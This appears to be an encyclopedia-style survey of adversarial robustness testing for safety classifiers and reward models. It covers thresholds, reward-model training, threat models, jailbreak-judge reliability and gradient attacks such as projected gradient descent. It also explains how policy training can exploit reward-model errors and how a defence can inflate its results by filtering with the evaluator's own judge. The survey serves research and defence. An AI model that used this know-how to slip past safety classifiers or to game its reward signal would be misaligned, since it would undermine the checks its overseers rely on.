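# Adversarial Robustness Testing of Classifiers and Reward Models

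## Classifiers, reward models and worst-case failure

Adversarial robustness testing is the search for inputs on which a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Ordinary testing counts errors on a sample of typical inputs, whereas an adversarial tester chooses inputs to cause errors, by hand or with a search program, and records how often that works and how much effort it takes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces such attacks back to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that cause errors in neural networks.

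A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as permitted and prohibited. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its outputs. For either kind of model, an adversarial input is one that a person or a search algorithm has chosen to make the model's verdict differ from the reference judgement. The reference judgement is the verdict that testers treat as correct, such as a careful human label or, for a game-playing program, the outcome of the game.

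### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers compute a number before they assign a label. A safety classifier, for example, screens a language model's inputs or outputs for prohibited content by assigning each message x a score s(x), say between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold t, and the system blocks the message if s(x) ≥ t and lets it through otherwise.

The threshold t determines two error rates. The missed-case rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful messages that score below t. The false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless messages that score at or above it. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, notes that misses expose users to unsafe content, while false alarms block safe content and make the product worse to use. Raising t reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages pass, and lowering it does the reverse. The operator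 can change t at any time without retraining the classifier, as *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) points out, so one trained classifier offers a range of error rates.

In practice, false alarms tend to limit how low the threshold can be set, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier with a 5% missed-case rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 950 of the harmful messages but also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. Operators therefore usually fix a small false-alarm rate first and accept the missed-case rate that comes with it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares classifiers this way. For each one, it finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items, then counts how many harmful items the classifier still catches. The comparison requires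 scores that are spread out. If nearly all of a model's scores are at 0 or 1, as *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes for classifiers that reason in text before they answer, moving the threshold barely changes which items are flagged.

A classifier can be stricter when false alarms do little harm. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to filter a story generator's output. If the classifier rejected a harmless sentence, the generator produced another one, so the researchers could set the rejection threshold very low and discard a good deal of acceptable text.

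### Reward models

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so reward models are trained on these preferences. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a human judge preferred. From these examples, the model learns a function R(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x with a single number. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model to turn its final internal state into a score.

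The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another to be

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(R(x, preferred) − R(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Training then minimises the loss

−log σ(R(x, preferred) − R(x, rejected)),

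averaged over all the pairs. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13. So training pushes hard on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and barely touches those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. This is still the working method: *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a recent family of reasoning models, uses a reward model with exactly this objective, built on a language model of 72 billion parameters.

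The loss depends only on differences between scores, which matters for robustness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy trained on comparisons and that its raw score does not measure usefulness.

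The other property is that the loss constrains scores only for the responses in the data. According to the same textbook, if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn crude preferences about format without learning to tell a true answer from a subtly false one. A response unlike any in the pairs still gets a score, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Developers use the scores in several ways:

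- In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model under training is called the policy.
- In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change.
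- In filtering, developers score a large batch of responses and keep the best for further training. They may also set a cut-off and discard whatever falls below it, in which case the reward model has become a classifier, with a missed-case rate and a false-alarm rate of its own.

### The penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning the policy does not usually train on the reward alone. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard objective, which training maximises:

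E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage of training, and the average is over prompts x and responses y that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probability distribution π has moved from π₀. It equals the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's responses. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

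If the starting policy would have given a certain response one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it half the time, the log-ratio is log 500, or about 6.2. With β = 0.1, the objective subtracts 0.62 from that response's score each time it appears. If the starting policy would have given the response one time in a million, the objective would subtract 1.3. The penalty is therefore largest for responses that have become common but that the starting policy would almost never have produced. It is much smaller when the trained policy stops giving a response that used to be common, because the average includes only responses the trained policy now gives.

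The penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point because reward scores are most reliable on responses similar to those in the training pairs, and the starting policy's responses are usually fairly similar to them. According to Lambert, most implementations in 2026 use a penalty of this kind. However, it only limits how far the policy moves and doesn't ensure that the policy improves. With enough training, the score can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall.

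### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is the expected error over inputs as they ordinarily arrive. Estimating it is easy: draw a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, score them and take the mean. Worst-case performance is the error on the most damaging input within some permitted set. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write it, for a classifier f with loss L, as

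E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ that differ from x by less than a set amount.

Random sampling does not give a good estimate of the worst case. Testers have to search for it, and a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure, so a tester can hardly tell this system from one that never fails.

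The gap opens at much higher failure rates once somebody is trying. Imagine a filter that misses 0.1% of harmful messages. On the average-case measure it is excellent, since it stops 999 in 1,000. Now let one person write 1,000 variants of a harmful message and submit them all. If each variant has an independent 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same formula gives the other entries:

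| Missed-case rate | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the filter lets through a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many tries. This greatly hinders someone who has to type each message but does little to stop an attacker who uses a program.

Real attempts are often not independent, as the calculation assumes. Variants of one message resemble each other, so a filter that catches the first will probably catch the second for the same reason. At the extreme, one message in every thousand could get through in any wording while the other 999 never do. Trying a thousand variants of a randomly chosen message would then have a 0.1% chance of success, the same as a single try. Dependence can also help the attacker, because someone who sees which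 variants came close and works from those will do better than someone making 1,000 blind draws. The average missed-case rate is the same in all these situations, so it is not enough to determine how well the filter will withstand an attack.

For some uses, average performance is the wrong measure. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one that has both an ordinary performance measure and a kind of catastrophic failure that must never happen in deployment.

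### Who or what applies the pressure

A hostile user wants a particular result, such as a prohibited answer, and usually sees only the deployed system's outputs. They can keep trying until they run out of patience or the operator closes their account.

Training a policy against a reward model amounts to a very long search for the reward model's errors, even though nobody set it up as an attack. The learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, so if the reward model overrates some kind of response and the policy happens to produce one, the next update makes that kind more likely. This can continue for thousands or millions of batches, with every response scored.

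Testers look for failures in order to report or repair them. They often have better access to the model than a hostile user, but far less time than a determined crowd of users or a training run. If they find no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how well their effort matches the pressure the model will face.

### Threat models and levels of access

A threat model specifies that comparison in advance by stating what the attacker wants, what they may change, what they can see and what resources they can use. Carlini and colleagues group these as goals, capabilities and knowledge, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds explicit limits on queries, computation and time. Both the goal and the permitted changes can be narrow. For example, someone attacking a malware detector wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for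 making a harmless program look malicious, and the altered program must still work as malware.

Carlini and colleagues argue that unless a robustness claim states the attacker's limits, it is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model itself. By the same logic, an attack that exceeds the stated limits may reveal something important about the system, but it does not refute the claim.

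An attacker usually has one of three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to an input moves the score. With grey-box access, the attacker can run the model freely on any input but cannot see the weights. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in this sense. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the deployed system's outputs, subject to any rate limits and additional filters the operator has installed.

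Usage varies, especially for "grey-box". NIST uses the term for anything between black-box and white-box access, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for partial views of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, source code and internal documents.

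White-box tests are the strictest because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not hold. The usual argument for applying these tests even when a company keeps its weights secret is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography. It says that designers should assume the enemy knows how the mechanism works and rely only on secrets that are easy to replace, such as keys. A model's weights are hard to replace. Keeping them secret also gives limited protection because attacks can transfer, meaning that an attacker can sometimes develop an attack on a model that is open to inspection and use it unchanged on one that is not.

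### Counting successes

Testers usually summarize results with the attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack produces the failure they defined in advance. That failure might be a harmful message getting past a safety classifier. In tests of reward models, it is typically a worse response scoring higher than a better one.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or targets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates mostly count targets, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow at each. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a success rate of 1% with one try per target and 98% with 392. The paper uses 392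 because a published comparison had allowed one method that many tries and another method only one.

Somebody also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and often that is another model, with errors of its own. Let α be the true success rate according to the reference judgement. The rate that testers can expect to report is then

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

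Suppose the true success rate α is 1%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but mislabels 5% of failures as successes. The expected reported rate is about 5.9%, of which about 5 percentage points are mislabelled failures. Two systems' reported rates may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems.

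### Training on the failures

In adversarial training, developers train the model on adversarial inputs that testers have found. They run a search against the current model, label the inputs it finds with the reference judgement, add them to the training data and train again. They then repeat the search against the new model, since it may have different weak points. For a reward model, each new example has to be a pair in which an ordinary good response is preferred to the adversarial one.

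NIST lists adversarial training among the most promising defences but notes that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. According to Ziegler and colleagues, it pushes a model to avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs. Nobody can list all such inputs for a model that reads free text, so developers judge the coverage by running further attacks.

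## What counts as an adversarial input

An attack success rate means little until testers agree on what an attack has to achieve, and researchers have used several definitions. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a broad one: an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make the model err. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put it in symbols. Let f be the classifier and O a "labelling oracle", an imaginary judge that gives every input its true label or declares that it has none. An adversarial input is then any x* that somebody has constructed so that

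f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

Nobody has O as a program, since anyone who did would use it in place of f. Testers can ask people for labels, but not for each of the millions of candidates a search may try. The narrower definitions exist partly to get around this problem.

### Small perturbations

The most studied definition starts from an ordinary input x with a known label. An altered input x′ is adversarial if it lies within a distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value, and *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* gives 8/255 as a typical limit. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets an attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Most papers also require the model to have classified x correctly, but Carlini and colleagues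 note that some count any change in the model's classification.

The advantage of the small-perturbation definition is that the altered image x′ inherits the label of the original x, so a program can score it without human judgement. However, the inherited label can be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers edited digits by hand within that limit until people read them as different digits. The model agreed with people on only 12% of these images, because it kept giving the old label, as guaranteed. It was therefore wrong by the reference judgement even though it had resisted the attack under the small-perturbation definition.

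Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, one that would solve this problem, is as hard as the original classification task. The measure would have to place every input closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new input perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Would a real attacker stay within the limit?

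Gilmer and colleagues make a different objection, which would stand even if the distance measure were perfect. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations, many of which cited security as their motive, and looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. They sorted attackers by what each may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
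|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems ordinary to a bystander | Innocuous-sounding audio that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

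An attacker can sometimes alter an input visibly and still succeed. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture has been visibly cropped. Many papers motivate small perturbations with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could just knock the sign over. An attacker could also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences in the survey increased the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made this crude attack easier.

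Researchers tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its stated limit of a 0.3 change per pixel. They changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of each change, and the defence failed on every image even though the digit stayed legible.

In a 2019 reply, Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-perturbation threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats, but argue that a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. On this view, robustness to small changes is necessary for security, and researchers can define it exactly and measure it. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise defend it as a minimal requirement. They acknowledge the objections that the definition is too weak, because real attackers ignore ε, and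 too strong, because it gives the attacker control of every pixel, which somebody putting stickers on a road sign does not have.

The reply holds only while ε is too small to change the true label. When ε is larger, a model that never changes its prediction makes mistakes, as the edited digits show. When ε is small enough, failing the test is good evidence that the model has a defect, but passing is little evidence that it can withstand an attacker who can repaint the background.

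How much ordinary accuracy to give up for this kind of robustness depends on how often attackers appear. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, made this point in a partial dissent included in the Gilmer paper. In one comparison reproduced there, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Changes that preserve meaning

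In text, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed, since one word can reverse a sentence. Researchers therefore usually require that the altered text keep its meaning, and many attacks try to ensure this by swapping words for near-synonyms. These swaps can still change the meaning. For example, suppose a film review says "The acting was unbelievable" and has the reference label "positive". If an attack replaces "unbelievable" with "implausible" and the classifier answers "negative", the classifier has read the new sentence correctly, but an automatic score that carries over the old label records a successful attack.

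Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two leading synonym attacks in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors and that many altered the meaning. When they tightened the attacks' automatic checks to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran 14 attack methods and showed each resulting text to five annotators. They accepted a text only if at least four annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Only about 10% of the texts passed. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports better results, with 378 participants choosing the original label for 72% of adversarial texts, compared with 89% of unaltered ones.

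Part of the gap between these two results comes from the voting rule. If each reader independently picks the original label 72% of the time, at least four out of five will do so for only 57% of texts. Even unaltered texts, for which readers pick the original label 89% of the time, would fail the rule one time in ten. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different attacks and harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

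Valid adversarial texts do exist. On the texts that survived the filtering in *Adversarial GLUE*, one strong language model's average score dropped from 93 to 42. But the benchmark overrepresents difficult cases, because it also kept automatically generated texts only if they fooled all three models used in the search.

### Unrestricted inputs

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) does not require the attacker to start from an existing input. Any input counts, however it was made, provided that its true label is clear. The paper proposes a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. To qualify, the model must correctly label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images, which prevents it from abstaining on everything. Attackers see the whole model and may submit any image. If every human judge agrees that the image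 shows a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle", the defence is broken. The main prize would go to the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days.

This definition is the closest to f(x*) ≠ O(x*), but applying it takes a lot of work because people have to judge every submission, so the contest rules limited each team to ten attacks a day. The rules also excluded ambiguous images. Excluding ambiguous inputs is easy with birds and bicycles but much harder with text.

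Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier to screen a story generator's output for injuries, and they wrote a definition for their labellers of what counted. A sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that a known injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. In one adversarial example, a character insists that he is fine, another tells him to look at his hand, and the final sentence, "It's your only one!", implies that he has lost the other. In a later, less clear example, a woman dies and meets her mother in the afterlife, and in the final sentence she sees her father there too, smiling at her. This implies that her father is dead, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether the sentence introduces an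 injury or only mentions an old one.

Attacks tend to push inputs towards borderline cases, especially once training has removed the obvious failures. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial items, compared with 0.39% of ordinary test items. Ziegler and colleagues found that their contractors' examples were often borderline, particularly against the better-trained classifiers. But when the researchers ran their own attacks, they found examples involving direct injury, so clear failures remained.

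Brown and colleagues would discard ambiguous cases. Ziegler and colleagues treated every "Unsure" label as an injury in training, because false alarms mattered little for their purposes. A test that includes ambiguous cases measures how well the classifier follows the rule for labeling them, as well as how often it makes clear mistakes.

### Pairs of responses for reward models

A reward model's score means nothing in isolation, so an adversarial input for one has to be a comparison. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if it produces two responses to a prompt x such that

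R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) while G(x, y₁) < G(x, y₂),

where R is the reward model under test and G is the reference. The reward model prefers y₁ and the reference prefers y₂.

A reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order by chance when they are nearly equal in quality. Suppose its error in scoring the difference between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model will reverse the order 46% of the time if the true difference is 0.1, but only 2% of the time if it is 2. An attack that makes trivial edits can therefore produce reversals without exposing a real weakness.

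In experiments where a second reward model served as the reference, Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter test:

z_R(x, y₁) > 0 and z_G(x, y₁) < −1.96.

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average for responses from the starting policy. The reward model must score the response above average while the reference scores it near the very bottom. The paper calls this the bottom 5%, but for normally distributed scores it is the bottom 2.5%, since the usual 5% covers both tails. On one set of prompts, a synonym-swapping attack succeeded 18.8% of the time by the first definition and never by the second. The researchers used only the first definition when the reference was human judges or language models, so those results lack the second definition's protection against near-ties.

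The definition of an adversarial input has to suit the type of model, as gibberish inputs show. An image of static has no true label for a classifier of birds and bicycles, so no answer the model gives is an error under Brown and colleagues' rules. The image isn't close to any ordinary photograph either. A reward model only has to rank responses, and the reference can easily rank gibberish below a sensible answer, so a reward model that scores the gibberish higher has clearly failed. Bukharin and colleagues found leading reward models that gave high scores to responses with random text in the middle.

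### Non-transitivity for game players

The result of a game is an indisputable reference judgement, but a loss does not show that the opponent found a flaw, because the opponent may simply have been better. Perfect play is infeasible in a game as complex as Go, so every program can in principle lose to a stronger one. Wang and colleagues, who studied Go programs, say they would hesitate to call a stronger player an attack, even if it had been trained with unusually little compute.

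They look instead for non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and that third player beats the adversary. This cycle could not occur if only strength at the game mattered, so the adversary must be exploiting something specific to the victim. Their adversaries met this test because they beat a superhuman program but lost to amateurs. They also tracked the computation each adversary used, to rule out the trivial attack of training a copy of the victim for longer.

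Non-transitivity is good evidence of an exploit, but an exploit can exist without it. An adversary that played well and also exploited the victim's weakness might beat every other player, and a test for non-transitivity would miss the exploit.

Small perturbations make little sense in Go. Wang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers made a program play badly by adding two stones to the board. A real opponent cannot place stones for the victim, and one who could would have easier ways to win. Wang and colleagues limited their own adversaries to legal moves.

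### Ordinary errors, changed conditions and poisoned data

An input is adversarial if someone chose it because the model gets it wrong, so the same input can be adversarial in one case and an ordinary error in another. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling a phone app that detects hot dogs, and some showed unaltered everyday objects such as a traffic cone. If the same photograph turned up in a random sample, the mistake would be an ordinary error. An attacker may be able to find even very rare errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite a study on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors although the model's error rate on random inputs was below one in 100 million.

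The word "attacker" makes the broad definition too narrow for reward models, because training a policy against a reward model also finds the reward model's errors, even though nobody intends an attack. The responses that expose these errors count as adversarial inputs only if the definition includes inputs found by a search process, such as policy training, as well as inputs chosen by people.

Natural distribution shift means that the inputs have changed since training without anyone targeting the model's weaknesses, for instance because a camera lens is dirty. Researchers usually measure its effect as an average. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, averages accuracy over types and severities of image corruption, but tests small perturbations using the worst change found.

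Someone who poisons training data attacks the model before it is finished. NIST classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur. The OECD's summary of NIST's taxonomy lists poisoning separately from evasion, the usual security term for attacks through adversarial inputs. A poisoned model may later fail on an input that contains a planted trigger, but the attacker created that weakness and did not have to search for it. Poisoning also works only on models that learn from data, whereas a deceptive input can fool hand-written rules and human guards too.

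### Who supplies the reference judgement

Every definition so far depends on a reference judgement, and for language models it is often unclear what that judgement should be about. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied. The exchange reveals no meaningful new weakness, because the user already had the text, but a simple rule that checks the output for harmful text would count it as a successful attack. A spammer also already has the text, but aims to get it past a filter. The same output can therefore be a trivial result in a test of what a model will disclose and a real failure for a filter meant to stop the text from spreading.

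Labels also depend on how a study defines harm. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled responses to harmful requests by whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. A study of real-world danger would have labelled some of these responses differently.

Because human labels are expensive, most studies use an AI judge, and the choice of judge can determine the result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared AI judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97% of the attacks that people considered successful, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was a false alarm. Three general chat models raised few false alarms but recognised between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

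In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people checked 6,642 responses that an AI judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The sample was deliberately difficult because it excluded every response the first judge had passed, including the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The finding therefore applies to disputed cases, not to judges' overall accuracy.

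Attacks that make many attempts and keep whatever the judge flags are especially likely to exploit its errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 10,000 harmless responses will almost certainly have at least one flagged and be wrongly counted as a success.

Defences can also benefit from the judge's errors. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence runs the evaluation's own judge on every response and withholds any that the judge flags as unsafe. When the evaluation applies the same judge to the released responses, the reported attack success rate is zero, because the defence has already removed everything the judge would flag. If the judge misses 30% of harmful responses, that 30% still reaches users. A filter that only resembles the judge gains a smaller advantage, because the two tend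 to miss the same things.

Both judge studies recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for misses, and a rate of zero stays at zero. To detect a circular evaluation, people have to label a sample of the responses the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not do this for its first judge, on the grounds that nearly all the labels would have gone to plain refusals.

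## Adaptive attacks: testing a defence with knowledge of how it works

An adaptive attack is a search for failures that testers design after studying a particular defence. Researchers came to expect tests of defences to include such attacks through their work on image classifiers, where many defences blocked the usual search method without removing the errors.

### Gradient search on a linear classifier

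The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above a threshold:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most ε. The best method is to add ε to every input with a positive weight and subtract ε from every input with a negative one. The score then rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

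With 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 in absolute size and ε = 0.03, the rise is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3. If the attacker chose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.01. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the directions deliberately. The rise also grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so with the same weights and ε the score would rise by about 45.

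*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why image classifiers fail on changes too small to see. The paper tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Over short distances, a neural network behaves almost as if it were linear, with the gradient of its loss with respect to the input taking the place of the weights. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. Anyone with white-box access can calculate it with the same software that trains the network. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and this single step made one digit classifier wrong on 89.4% of images.

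### Projected gradient descent

A single large step works only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. (When used as an attack it climbs the loss, despite the name.) It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
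2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often several hundred times, and check whether the classifier gives the wrong label.

In symbols, each round computes

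xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

If a pixel's original value is 100 and ε is 8, its value must stay between 92 and 108. A step of 2 from 107 would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. Testers usually run the procedure from several random starting points, because one run can get stuck.

Developers can use the same search for adversarial training by running it on every batch of training images and training on the results.

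### Defences that hide their gradients

Gradient search can fail even when adversarial inputs are plentiful, because the gradient may be useless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, in which an undefended classifier's output scores are rounded very finely. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded scores exactly the same, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The classifier still gives practically the same labels, including the wrong ones. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it, or compare scores at points further apart.

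Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that real defences often worked like this. They examined nine from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed white-box robustness. Seven hid their gradients, for one of these reasons:

- The defence contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The researchers ran the defence unchanged but substituted a smooth function for that step when calculating the gradient.
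- The defence made random changes, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. The researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- The defence involved a very long chain of calculations, along which the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The researchers used a smooth approximation or rewrote the problem in different variables.

These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. The developers of one random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack that covered more of its random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran it, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Another team had combined its defence with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The model had trained against an attack that didn't work properly, and its true accuracy was at most 30%, lower than with adversarial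 training alone. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both relied on adversarial training, and the researchers could not push either below its claimed accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a gradient search is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access.
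- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient search finds none.
- A much larger ε does not produce a much higher success rate.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change every pixel to any value.

The last sign is the easiest to interpret because an attacker with no limit on the changes could replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should be zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, one many-step attack left a model with 16% accuracy under these conditions. The researchers attributed this to a fault in the attack.

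A more recent defence shows how large the error can be. It classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks. They also observed that unlimited changes aimed at the label "cat" produced images with cat-like features, as they often do with robust models. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, built up an adaptive attack in stages and measured accuracy on 100 images from each of two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred):

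| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy with a simpler way of combining predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

An existing check would have exposed the problem. Testers retrain the classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial input nearby, then see whether the attack finds it. The attack from the original evaluation found it only 60% of the time.

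Attacks can have faults too. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, the attack applied the limit separately at each stage, so the total change could be ten times too large. One of the defence's developers found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the limit and the original defence.

### Taking the worst result for each input

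Testers usually run several attacks, and they can report either the accuracy under the best single attack or the share of images on which every attack fails. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and attack B fools it on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so the first method gives 60%. But an attacker can try both, and both attacks fail only on the last 30 images, so the second method gives 30%.

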